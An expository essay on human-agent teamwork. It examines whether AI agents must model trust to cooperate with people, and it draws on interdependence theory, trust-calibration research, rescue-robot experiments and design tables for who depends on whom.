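# Whether AI agents must model trust and other social constructs to work with people, and the argument from interdependence

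## Joint activity, dependence and trust

Human-agent teamwork is the study of how people work with artificial agents, meaning robots or programs that take in information about their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The field draws on robotics, artificial intelligence and the psychology of human teams. Members of a human team keep track of who is reliable, who has promised what and who expects help from whom. Some researchers think an agent must do something similar to work well with people, while others think careful design, broad training or the human partner's adaptability can make this unnecessary.

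Both sides use everyday words such as "trust" and "depend" in technical senses, which an example can illustrate. After an earthquake, a medic and a robot search a damaged building. The robot clears rubble that the medic cannot lift, and the medic treats victims, which the robot cannot do. Either may fail or be late. The robot's battery may run out in a doorway, or a badly hurt victim may keep the medic in one room for half an hour.

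Teams like this exist. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 real-world search and rescue missions, though researchers have more often tested such teams in detailed simulations. The simulation used in *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx, 2026) is close to the example. A person and a virtual robot remove rocks from in front of a buried victim. The robot can move both large and small rocks, while the person is weaker but better at foreseeing which removal will bring other rocks down.

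### Working together and depending on each other

Joint activity is work in which two or more parties must coordinate because what each does affects what the others can or should do. The idea comes from Herbert Clark's work on conversation, and *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended it to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. Under the paper's criteria, the parties must intend to work together and their work must be interdependent. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet, and two researchers who each write half a paper are working in parallel. The robot and the medic would also be working in parallel if the robot cleared the east wing while the medic treated people in the west wing and neither had to wait for the other. Their activity becomes joint when the medic can't reach the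 next patient until the robot clears the rubble.

Whether a robot can intend anything is debatable, so intention is an awkward criterion for joint activity with machines. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for building robots as teammates, relies on interdependence instead. It defines an activity as joint when each party's actions depend on the other's over a sustained sequence.

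In their account, a party is dependent when it lacks some of the capacity it needs in a given situation to do a job competently alone. Capacity means knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. The medic is dependent at a blocked doorway, and so is a robot that has strong arms but an empty battery. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage their dependencies, and these relationships can create new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the missing sight, but the person now needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, once the medic in the damaged building relies on the robot for access, she needs a way to tell it which door to open first.

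A hard dependence exists when one party cannot do the task without the other. The medic cannot reach a victim behind a concrete slab unless the robot moves it. A soft dependence exists when help is optional but useful. If the robot tells the medic that moving the slab will take ten minutes longer than planned, she can treat someone else in the meantime. Without the message, she would still have reached the victim but wasted ten minutes. Johnson and colleagues give everyday examples of such help, such as saying "I'm running late", "Watch your step" or "It has started to rain". They suspect that how teams handle soft dependencies separates the great ones from the good ones, though they base this on their own experience and have not measured it.

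Whether a dependence is hard or soft varies with circumstances. Suppose the medic could move a heap of bricks by hand in an hour. Her dependence on the robot is soft if the victim behind the bricks has a broken wrist, but hard if the victim is bleeding. Soft dependence is also more difficult to plan for, because a task plan can list every slab that only the robot can lift but can hardly list every moment when a warning would help.

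### What trust is

Trust is relevant because dependence exposes each party to the other's failures. The most widely used definition comes from management research, where *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, and it holds whether or not the truster can monitor or control the other party. A medic who is ready to crawl under a beam while the robot holds it up trusts the robot in this sense.

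Three perceived qualities of the partner feed this willingness:

- Ability is skill within a specific domain. The medic may trust the robot to lift a beam and not to judge whether the ceiling will hold. For Mayer and colleagues the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds "to do what?"
- Benevolence is the partner's wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive.
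- Integrity is the partner's adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistency alone is too little, since a partner can be consistently selfish.

Mayer and colleagues add a fourth factor, the trusting person's stable propensity to trust others. It matters most before that person has any evidence about the particular partner.

Ability is easy to attribute to a robot, but benevolence and integrity are harder, and the original definition of trust covers only a partner whom the person perceives as acting with a will of its own. Mayer and colleagues point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. A sceptic could say that the medic likewise takes a risk on her robot without trusting it. Lee and See broadened the definition in *Trust in automation* (2004) to avoid this objection. They define trust as the attitude that an agent,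 which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They support this extension with studies in which people reacted to computers much as they react to human collaborators. That evidence justifies speaking of the medic's trust, but it does not settle whether the robot has any benevolence towards her that she could be right or wrong about.

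Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person compares their trust in the partner with the risk they perceive in the situation, leaving aside their view of the partner. The medic goes under the beam when her trust exceeds the perceived risk. If an aftershock raises the perceived risk above her trust, she waits outside, even though she trusts the robot as much as before. Someone who saw only her refusal might wrongly conclude that she had lost faith in the robot. Mayer and colleagues proposed this comparison for others to test and gave no common scale for trust and risk. In their model, the outcome also changes the medic's later view of the robot's ability, which improves if the beam holds and worsens if it slips.

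People can also cooperate without trust. According to Mayer and colleagues, this can happen when an outside authority will punish the partner for cheating, when nothing important is at stake, or when the partner's own motives plainly lead to the behaviour one wants. The medic could work all day beside a robot she distrusts if a remote operator watched every lift and could stop the arm. A partner can also be predictable without being trusted. If a manager always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment and so will not risk bringing any. Smooth teamwork is therefore weak evidence that team members trust one another, including in experiments that report only how well a team performed.

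### Trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Trust is one party's attitude towards another, while trustworthiness is how far that other party can in fact be relied on for a given task in a given situation. Reliance is the act of depending on another party, with or without trust. Lee and See describe a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so workload, self-confidence or lack of time can affect whether trust leads to reliance. The medic may trust the robot but still move a few bricks herself because calling it over would take too long, or she may distrust it but still rely on it because there is no other way in. Careful experiments therefore measure trust and reliance separately, as Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) did in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication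 style*, an online study of human-robot teamwork with 72 participants.

Calibrated trust matches the other party's trustworthiness, so that reliance is neither too great nor too small. Lee and See call relying too much on automation misuse and relying too little on it disuse, and they describe examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused the automated navigation system by not intervening when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

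*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, cites conflicting findings on whether calibrating trust improves performance by itself. If the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, knowing when to trust the machine gains little, because the person would also have failed where the machine does. It can also be right to rely on the weaker performer when the stronger one is needed elsewhere. The medic might clear small debris from a doorway more neatly than the robot, but she should still leave it to the robot because nobody else can treat the victims.

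### Trust in two directions

The robot also depends on the medic. It uses battery power to open a room, and that effort is wasted if she does not arrive in time to treat whoever is inside. Mayer and colleagues state that their model covers trust in one direction, from one party to another, so the medic's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the medic have to be treated separately.

A person's trust in an agent is a state of mind, which the agent can only estimate. It differs from the agent's own assessment of how far it can rely on the person for a task, which many researchers call artificial trust. A robot that opens rooms for a medic might track either or both. Whether the medic will reach a room within ten minutes is a question about her trustworthiness, while whether she believes the robot will have the room open in ten minutes is a question about her trust. The answers can differ,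 since a dependable medic may have no confidence in the robot and an exhausted one may have far too much. If the medic is likely to be late, the robot should open a different room first. If she doubts the robot without good reason, it may do better to keep the same order and send her a progress report.

*Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) records two objections to the phrase "artificial trust" from three workshops on the subject. People dislike the prospect of a machine classing them as untrustworthy, and some researchers think only humans can trust and would rather speak of expectation or reliability. The paper keeps the term but uses it to mean an agent's internal model of someone's trustworthiness, which the agent uses to decide whether to rely on them and which need not resemble human trust. For example, a robot that needs help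 might "distrust" a person who is busy and far away and ask someone idle and close by instead, which implies nothing about the busy person's character. This definition answers much of the objection to the word, but it does not remove the worry about machines rating people.

### Three things "the agent models trust" can mean

The claim that an agent must model trust is strong or weak depending on what counts as a model.

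An agent models trust in the explicit sense when it stores trust as a separate quantity and reasons with it. The robot might store a probability of 0.8 that the medic arrives within ten minutes of a call, lower it each time she is late, and use it when choosing the next room. Tielman and colleagues mention such an internal variable as one way to implement artificial trust, though their definition does not specify an implementation.

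An agent with an implicit model responds to the same evidence without storing it separately. Suppose engineers train the robot in simulation with thousands of medics, some quick and some slow. After its medic arrives late twice, the robot starts to favour rooms where the victims can wait. A falling estimate of her punctuality would have changed its behaviour in the same way, but nobody can find such an estimate in the program.

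Designed-in support is behaviour that a designer fixes in advance. An engineer who knows that medics need warning of delays can make the robot announce every delay to every medic in the same way. The robot does not have to represent trust, because the engineer has already worked out what the medics need. Johnson and colleagues ask designers to make a robot's conduct easy for a partner to see, anticipate and influence, and say they do not advocate any particular internal model for either party.

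Explicit models, implicit models and designed-in support are simple to tell apart in principle. One can read and edit an explicit model, but can detect an implicit one only by seeing the agent treat a reliable partner differently from an unreliable one. Designed-in support stays the same whoever the partner is.

An explicit memory can also improve teamwork without being a model of trust. Kim and colleagues collected 209 "collaboration patterns", each of which records a situation in the rubble and a sequence of actions to take in it. They loaded one pattern into the robot's memory before new sessions began. Across 20 participants and 160 rounds, the rate of successful rescues rose from 25.7% to 41.3%, and the average time fell by 283 seconds. Kim and colleagues claim that such patterns have an advantage over the opaque parameters of a learned policy because a person can inspect and revise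 them. The pattern they loaded came from a group of 38 that contained only robot actions, so it helped the robot decide what to do itself.

### Social constructs and the question at issue

Researchers in this field call trust a social construct, meaning that it exists, or has force, because of how people regard and treat one another. A promise, for example, binds only where people recognise promises. The other constructs at issue are commitment, role, norm and common ground. A commitment is an undertaking to a partner that creates an expectation, and a duty to give notice if it cannot be met. A role is the part that others expect someone to play, such as medic. A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct. Common ground is what the parties know or accept, and know that they share.

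The medic uses all of these in the building without effort. She expects the robot to finish the doorway it has started, and to tell her if it cannot. The question is whether the robot must represent such things to be a good partner to her, and if so, in which of the three senses.

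## The argument from interdependence

The main argument that an agent must represent trust starts from the dependence between partners. It joins claims that several groups of researchers made for different purposes:

1. People and agents who work together on complex tasks engage in joint activity.
2. Joint activity consists in managing interdependence.
3. A party that depends on someone who may fail has to trust them.
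4. Trust comes to match trustworthiness only through interaction.
5. An agent that works with people must therefore take part in that interaction.
6. The agent must therefore represent trust.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) described work with machines as joint activity in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. Johnson and colleagues then built their Coactive Design method around managing interdependence. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) called the knowledge, skills and strategies needed for this "teaming intelligence". The link from risk to trust goes back to Mayer and colleagues. In a 2021 chapter, *The role of interdependence in trust*, Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw argued that interdependence allows people to calibrate their trust in a machine. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) come closest to the argument's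 conclusion in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, where they hold that artificial agents, like people, need some ability to work out what others believe and want.

The argument does not specify whether it concerns the person's trust in the agent or the agent's trust in the person. Writers on calibration mostly mean the former, since a person who trusts a faulty machine too much may get hurt. An agent could represent that trust, or it could hold artificial trust in the person. Even if the medic in the damaged building must be able to calibrate her trust in the robot, it does not follow that the robot must assess how far to trust her. An argument for that would have to start from the robot's dependence on her, such as the battery power it wastes when she is late.

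### Whether work with a machine is joint activity

Klein and colleagues set four requirements for joint activity. Participants must enter into a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work together and to signal before dropping out. They must also be able to predict one another and to direct one another, and they must maintain common ground. Klein and colleagues did not think machines met these requirements, and wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into such a compact. They hoped that agents might one day join a team in the way a young child or a novice can, taking things literally, anticipating poorly and often missing nuance.

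Critics of the team metaphor say that an AI system is a tool, not a partner, because it has no goals of its own to set aside for the team, it cannot make a promise in the full sense, and nobody can hold it to account when it fails. A medic who lifts rubble with a winch depends on it, but they are not colleagues. If a robot is only a more complex tool, the argument from interdependence fails at its first step, and engineers should spend their effort on making the robot reliable and easy to control.

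One reply is that "tool or partner?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is about function, whether each party's actions depend on the other's as the work goes on. The second is about experience, whether the person feels that they are working with someone. The third is about responsibility, who must answer for a failure. The robot functions as a partner if it changes the order of rooms because the medic is late, and she changes her route because it has found a blocked door. One medic may experience it as a colleague and another as a machine. In either case, people and organisations are responsible for failures.

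The argument from interdependence needs only the functional sense, and Coactive Design defines joint activity functionally. The objection therefore does not defeat the first step, but it does limit what one can conclude from it. How a robot functions does not show that it is benevolent towards the medic or that it is bound by its commitments as she is by hers. The word "teammate" can suggest both, and a medic who believes this may rely on goodwill that does not exist.

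Johnson and Vera think that a need for teaming always appears as a technology matures. One of their everyday examples is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The first model bumped around the room at random. A later one maps the room, shows its owner which areas it has cleaned, reports when it has finished and accepts a schedule. The makers aimed for full automation, but even for a task as simple as vacuuming, they ended up adding ways for the owner to follow and steer the machine.

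Johnson and Vera's comparison of Google's driverless cars, now run by Waymo, with Tesla's driver-assistance system is less convincing today. Google's designers treated people as inert passengers, while Tesla's had to think about the driver from the start. Johnson and Vera took the fact that only Tesla's cars were then on sale as a point in favour of teaming. Waymo has since opened a commercial service in several US cities with nobody at the wheel, so a machine can evidently take over a role without teaming with the person who used to fill it.

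Engineers removed the dependence on a driver, but driverless cars still have to coordinate with other people, such as firefighters. San Francisco's fire department has complained that some driverless cars got in the way of its crews at emergencies. This supports Johnson and Vera's general claim, although their own example no longer does.

### What happens when designers neglect interdependence

If joint activity consists in managing interdependence, a more capable agent would not always make a better team. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested this prediction with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them to a drop zone in a set order. Each player sees only the blocks in its current room, and neither can see the other. The researchers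 made the agent flawless at its own job so that nobody could trust it too much. It reported when it had finished a task and gave no other information.

Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played four versions of the game:

- In the least autonomous version, the student directed every action of the agent, such as going to a room, entering it and picking up a block.
- A slightly more autonomous agent combined several actions, so that one command sent it to a room and through the door.
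- A still more autonomous agent accepted an order to find a colour and chose for itself which rooms to search.
- The fully autonomous agent needed only one order, to achieve the goal, and decided for itself which block to look for or deliver.

The students found the agent less demanding as its autonomy rose, but they also found it harder to tell what the agent was doing and what it would do next, a problem the researchers call opacity. Both trends were statistically clear. *RT4T*, a later account of the same experiment by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, adds that delegating the choice of room has two drawbacks. The person no longer knows about the decision, and the agent makes it without information that the person had.

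Coordination was worst with full autonomy. The two players spent more time holding blocks of the same colour, so one of them was wasting effort, and the agent blocked the person's way into a room far more often. Teams lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them in this version. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose the version in which the agent picked the rooms and they kept control of the overall plan, while only 17% chose full autonomy.

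The result for speed is much weaker. Average completion times followed the predicted pattern, with the shortest for the version just short of full autonomy, but the differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that full autonomy was not the fastest version for 83% of the students (20 of 24). But with four versions to compare, we would expect that for 75% of them (18 of 24) by chance alone.

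The experiment therefore shows that an opaque agent causes friction, but not whether the friction slowed the teams down or how to remedy it. The researchers deliberately left out all support for coordination except the completion report, and they did not test a version that restored any of it. An agent that announced "I am fetching the red block" might have prevented most of the duplicated work, and a programmer could write that announcement in advance. Since the agent never failed, the students had no chance to learn how far to trust it.

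Johnson and Vera discuss a larger and messier case, the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which had so much automation that it was supposed almost to sail itself. It needs about 55 sailors, a third of the crew of a slightly larger frigate, but it also achieves about a third of what a frigate does, so the automation gained very little per sailor. The Navy can also use only experienced sailors, and each crew trains for 18 months instead of six. Johnson and Vera blame designers who did not treat the crew as part of the system. One case cannot establish that explanation, because a new class of warship can disappoint for many other reasons.

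### How interaction lets a person test trust

Johnson and Bradshaw's chapter brings trust into the argument by extending the model of Mayer and colleagues to the decision to enter a risk-taking relationship, the point where a person acts on their trust and becomes exposed to a partner's failure. The medic makes such a decision when she crawls under the beam. She makes many of these decisions in joint activity, and can use what she learns from each one in the next. According to the summary of the chapter in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* (Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, 2024), interdependence allows people and machines to explore trust actively and continuously, provided that the machine is observable, predictable and directable.

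Those three properties recur throughout this literature. As early as 2002, Christoffersen and Woods, in *How to make automated systems team players*, said that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, a short paper from the Coactive Design project, defines all three:

- Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of one's status and of what one knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
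- Predictability means that others can anticipate one's actions well enough to rely on them in their own plans.
- Directability means that others can influence what one does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a timely warning.

The paper illustrates them with a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in which a team of scientists worked with a robot in a distant desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They often did not understand why it had made a decision. The robot also took some actions on its own, and the scientists could not intervene.

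Each property helps people test their trust in a different way. Because the robot in the damaged building is observable, the medic can notice that its grip slipped twice this morning. Because it is predictable, she can tell that something is wrong when it has spent 25 minutes clearing a doorway that usually takes ten. Directability makes the test less risky. She can stop the arm at any moment, so she can let the robot lift a small stone near her before she lets it lift a beam above her. Johnson and Vera observe that people who can limit or quickly change a teammate's actions become more confident, while people without such controls tend to become mistrustful and overcautious.

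Directability also weakens the claim that dependence calls for trust. Someone with a good enough stop button needs less trust in an agent, just as people need less trust in a partner whom an outside authority keeps in line. Dependence on a fallible partner therefore calls for a mix of trust and control that varies with the task. A medic under a falling beam has no time to press a stop button, so she has to rely on trust.

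Simple objects show how little a machine may need to do for people to calibrate their trust in it. Someone who doubts an old chair can look at the joints, press on the seat and lower their weight gradually. The chair contributes only its creaking. A cash machine contributes more. It displays the balance, requires confirmation, has a cancel key and prints a receipt. A nervous customer can withdraw a small sum first and check the account afterwards. The customer adjusts their trust to the evidence, although the machine stores no estimate of that trust. Its designers anticipated customers' doubts and included features to address them.

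The opposite case is an autopilot on an aircraft whose wings are icing up. Klein and colleagues describe how the ice makes the lift uneven and the autopilot compensates without the pilots noticing. The pilots may not learn of the problem until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. They then take over too late, or take over unprepared and have to struggle with the controls. Klein and colleagues say that this kind of problem has contributed to several aviation incidents and accidents. The pilots had been interacting with the autopilot throughout the flight, but nothing in that interaction showed them that it was nearing its limit, so they trusted it as much as before even as it became less trustworthy.

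The autopilot example shows that interaction is not enough to calibrate trust. It is also not the only way to do so, since the medic can read the robot's test results or ask a colleague who has worked with it. But she cannot learn from either how the robot is performing today, with this battery and this rubble. A careful version of the argument is that people need informative interaction to keep their trust calibrated while conditions change. This version is enough for the rest of the argument, because conditions do change in most of the work that interests these authors.

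### An experiment on dependence and calibration

Verhagen and colleagues tested the claim that interdependence helps people calibrate trust. They split 80 people, most of them aged 18 to 24, into four groups of 20. Each person played a ten-minute rescue game with a virtual agent called RescueBot. In the first group, the person and the agent could each do everything alone (complete independence). In the second, their tasks were complementary, so only RescueBot could clear obstacles and only the person could rescue victims. In the third, joint action was optional, but they were four times faster together than alone. In the fourth, they had to carry out every action together.

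RescueBot also forecast rain three times during the game, each time telling the player either to take shelter or to carry on. A player caught outside in extreme rain lost ten points. The first and third pieces of advice were right. The second was wrong, and RescueBot then explained the error and apologized. After each shower, the players rated their trust in RescueBot on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings and, in the last column, the correlation between a group's ratings and the share of forecasts that had been correct so far (100%, then 50%, then 67%).

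| Group | After first forecast (right) | After second (wrong) | After third (right) | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Complementary tasks | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional joint action | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Required joint action | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Trust fell in every group after the wrong forecast and partly recovered after the next right one. The final rating was clearly lower than the first in the groups with joint action, but not reliably different from it in the groups without. An agent that has been right two times out of three deserves less trust than one with a perfect record, so the lasting drop was the more accurate response. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint action makes trust calibration more accurate.

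The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The study did not test whether the four correlations differ from one another, and each correlation rests on three ratings from the same 20 people. The stronger correlations and the lasting drop also largely reflect the same fact, since a group whose trust falls further and recovers less will track a record of 100, 50 and 67% more closely. The type of dependence had no detectable effect on behaviour. The four groups of players followed good advice and ignored bad advice about equally often, although they had to decide before they could know which was which.

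The experiment also did not quite vary dependence. Players with complementary tasks could not get past an obstacle without RescueBot, which is a hard dependence, yet their trust followed the same pattern as that of players who could do everything alone. All 80 players, including those in "complete independence", also depended on the forecasts in the same way. If the finding holds up, it concerns the effect of acting side by side. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that joint action raises the perceived risk of relying on the agent, but say this needs further study.

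RescueBot ran on fixed rules. It recorded which areas the team had searched and which victims it had found, but it did not estimate anyone's trust, and it gave every player the same apology. The players' trust in it still followed its track record.

### From taking part to representing trust

RescueBot and the cash machine both take part in calibrating trust without representing trust themselves. The argument therefore does not establish that agents must model trust to work with people. If people need only an agent whose state they can see, whose actions they can anticipate and whose course they can change, designers can arrange that in advance.

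The best success story in Johnson and Vera is of this kind. In 2002 NASA's Ames Research Center supplied an AI planner for the Mars Exploration Rovers. Mission engineers entered each day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each. The planner returned an optimal schedule but moved everything, so the engineers could hardly check or change it. They called it "the blender" and nearly dropped it from the mission. They asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction watched them work and recommended a deeper change, and the developers wrote an algorithm that improves the schedule while moving the engineers' own placements as little as possible. The engineers then produced plans much faster than anyone had expected, and NASA went on to use the planner for later Mars missions and for crew schedules on the International Space Station. The planner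 stores where engineers put each activity, but no information about whether they trust it.

Supporters of the stronger conclusion reply that designers cannot foresee every dependence, because dependencies change during the work. Johnson and Vera complain that engineers usually hard-code who depends on whom, which makes a system's behaviour "rigid and brittle". Klein and colleagues make the same complaint about the alarms that signal when a machine is in trouble. Designers usually set a fixed threshold, which takes no account of context, so the alarm sounds too early and too often, or too late and too seldom. Suppose an engineer sets the rescue robot to report every delay of more than five minutes. A medic tying a tourniquet does not want the message, while a medic standing idle at a blocked door would have liked it after one minute. The engineer can write a rule for each of these situations,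 but an aftershock may create another that nobody anticipated.

This reply is good, but it proves less than its supporters need. It shows that the agent must keep track of something during the work. In the tourniquet case, the robot must track what the medic is doing, and it should hold its message whether or not she trusts it. Johnson and Vera ask for an understanding of interdependence. Klein and colleagues ask that agents model the other participants' intentions and actions, for example by noticing when someone is in difficulty. Both require a partner model, but an agent could meet either requirement without representing trust.

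Trust itself matters when two partners are in the same situation and differ only in how much they trust the robot. One medic might inspect every beam the robot has propped up, losing minutes each time, while another walks under without looking. The first needs evidence that the props hold, and the second needs a warning that the robot has never lifted concrete of this kind. An agent can give each medic what she needs only if it is sensitive to this difference in trust. The robot must also be sensitive to such differences when it relies on people, for example when two medics have the same schedule but one is always late.

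Falcone and Castelfranchi give a more theoretical reason for modeling a partner's mind. They distinguish the actual dependence between two parties from the dependence each believes in, and point out that people act on what they believe. Suppose the robot can hear breathing through a wall, but the medic doesn't know this. She depends on the robot to find a buried child, but she will never ask it to. A robot that reasons only about the actual dependence will wait for her request. Designers could have the robot list its abilities at the start of every mission, which would prevent this misunderstanding but not ones they didn't anticipate.

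Falcone and Castelfranchi's claim that agents need a theory of mind is conditional, however. They want to describe an "extended sociality" in which people and artificial agents negotiate, exchange favours and come into conflict as well as collaborate. Such an agent obviously has to reason about what others believe. A robot that clears doorways for one medic interacts with people in far fewer ways, and their theory, which they did not test experimentally, does not show that this robot needs a theory of mind.

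Klein and colleagues warn that a more adaptable agent may be less predictable. The more a system adjusts to its operator's way of working, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust in return, because the system keeps changing. A robot that inspects its props for the cautious medic and hurries for the confident one will confuse anyone who works with it on both shifts. It may also confuse the cautious medic when it starts treating her as confident. An agent that models trust to help calibrate it could thus weaken predictability, one of the three properties that make calibration possible.

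The "must" in the conclusion can therefore mean at least three things. The weakest reading is that designers must support interdependence. The iced-up autopilot, the Mars planner and the friction in Blocks World all support this reading, which places no requirements on the agent's internal workings. A stronger reading is that the agent must respond to evidence about trust, so that it treats the cautious medic and the careless one differently. The case for this reading is strongest when partners vary, conditions change and mistakes have serious consequences. An implicit model of trust would meet this requirement.

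The argument from interdependence does not establish the strongest reading of the claim, that an agent must hold an explicit model of trust, because it does not rule out a learned sensitivity to trust that works equally well. Defending the explicit model requires a further reason. An explicit estimate of trust might improve decisions in ways that training alone does not, or people might need to be able to read and correct what the agent has concluded about them.

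## How dependence between a person and an agent is represented

Anyone who wants an agent to handle dependence well must first write down who depends on whom, and for what. Engineers do this with tables of tasks, researchers on multi-agent systems with networks of abilities and beliefs, and social psychologists with grids of outcomes. The choice affects what the agent has to represent, because an engineer can finish using a table before the robot starts work, while a network of beliefs is useful only to someone who keeps it up to date during the work.

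### Tables of who can do what

Coactive Design includes a worksheet called the interdependence analysis table. A designer splits the work into steps and lists the capacities each step requires. She then rates whether each party, as the performer, could do the whole step alone, do it alone but not reliably, contribute only with help, or do nothing. She also rates the other party's help as impossible, necessary (a hard dependence), or useful because it makes the work faster or more reliable (a soft dependence).

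The system that keeps airliners from colliding in mid-air is a convenient example. It listens for signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft, and if one comes too close it tells the pilot to climb or descend. A simplified table might look like this:

| Step | Collision-avoidance system | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the other aircraft | Can do it day or night, but misses aircraft without a working transponder | Can do it only in clear weather, but is a useful support for the system |
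| Choose a way out | Can do it, and coordinates with the same system on the other aircraft | Can do it, but unreliably, because she cannot tell which way the other aircraft will go |
| Fly the manoeuvre | Cannot do it on most airliners, though the autopilot can on some newer ones | Can do it |

The designer traces possible workflows by picking a performer for each step. In the usual workflow, the system detects the other aircraft and chooses the manoeuvre, and the pilot flies it. On some newer airliners, the autopilot flies it while the pilot watches. If the other aircraft has no transponder, the pilot has to do every step herself.

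Each workflow has its own design requirements. A pilot who flies the manoeuvre must learn within seconds which way to go, so the system speaks the instruction. A pilot who watches the autopilot must be able to see what it is about to do and take over. The designer works out these requirements beforehand and the finished system does not store the table, so the method tends to produce support that is built in at design time.

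A table of capacities can still omit the reason a workflow fails. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The collision-avoidance system had told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Each crew was able to fly the manoeuvre their system called for, so the table would have shown a sound workflow. It does not record whether a crew will follow the system when a controller contradicts it.

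### Adding willingness and permission

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, extended the table to cover more of what can go wrong. Johnson and Bradshaw had already proposed a trust column in their 2021 chapter, but that column covered only trust in the performer and did not divide trust into parts a designer could assess separately.

The newer table lists three possible performers for each step: the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. The designer gives each performer a tick or a cross for competence (can they do it?), willingness (will they do it?) and external factors (do circumstances and rules allow it?). A single cross rules out that performer.

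The worked example is a person and a kitchen robot making fries. The robot may not hold a knife. The person does not know how to fry, is afraid of burns, and refuses to peel potatoes alone. These constraints give the following result:

| Step | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peel | No (unwilling) | Yes | Yes |
| Chop | Yes | No (not permitted) | No (not permitted) |
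| Fry | No (unable and unwilling) | Yes | No (unable and unwilling) |

The table automatically derives from these answers which of five arrangements are feasible: either party works alone, either works with optional support, or the two must work together. The designer then chooses among the feasible arrangements, and the method does not recommend one.

In the peeling example, willingness depends on the role as well as the person, since the same cook refuses to peel alone but will peel in company. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also describe the reverse, where someone may happily carry a light box alone and be irritated by a robot's help, yet welcome that help with a heavy box. A designer who considered only strength would have the robot help with both boxes.

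The table counts support as possible only where joint performance is possible, so it rules out any help from the robot with chopping, even though the robot could pass potatoes without touching a knife. An earlier version rated supporters separately, but it had 24 cells for each step, compared with nine in the current version, and the researchers who tried it found it overwhelming.

The entries also go out of date. If the robot may use a knife only when nobody is nearby, the entry for chopping changes whenever someone walks into the kitchen. There is also no way to record doubt with a tick or a cross, so the method works only for someone who already knows the answers.

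Five people tried the final version in an online session. Two were firefighters from a department that already steers a robot by tablet, and three were researchers. They had 20 minutes to plan how a firefighter and a more autonomous robot would find people in a burning building. They agreed on a completed table, and four of the five said it would help with planning.

However, the participants struggled with the definitions. For example, they disagreed about whether a firefighter who steers the robot from outside is performing the movement, supporting it, or performing it jointly with the robot. They also wanted criteria for choosing among the feasible arrangements. One participant would not use the table in rapidly changing situations, which is a serious restriction for a rescue team because conditions can change with every aftershock.

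### Networks of beliefs about dependence

A completed table contains a single account of who needs whom. The dependence networks in Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* also record what each party believes about this dependence. Those beliefs may be wrong, as when the medic did not know that her robot could hear breathing through a wall.

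An agent, which in their theory can be a person or a machine, has power over a task if it has the actions, plans and resources to succeed with high probability in the given circumstances. One agent objectively depends on another for a task when it lacks this power and the other has it. In symbols, for agents *i* and *j*:

ObjDep(*i*, *j*, task) = LackOfPower(*i*, task) and Power(*j*, task)

This relation holds whatever the two agents believe or want. Falcone and Castelfranchi also include cases in which *i* has means of its own that are merely less convenient, so the definition covers soft dependence as well as hard. Subjective dependence is the same relation as *i* believes it to be:

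SubjDep(*i*, *j*, task) = *i* believes ObjDep(*i*, *j*, task)

Drawing up the network requires knowing each agent's goals, actions, plans and resources, and what it believes about those of the others. One can then work out who could help with a given task and who is in a strong position to bargain. An agent's position is strong if many potential helpers need something from it in return and have few other places to get it.

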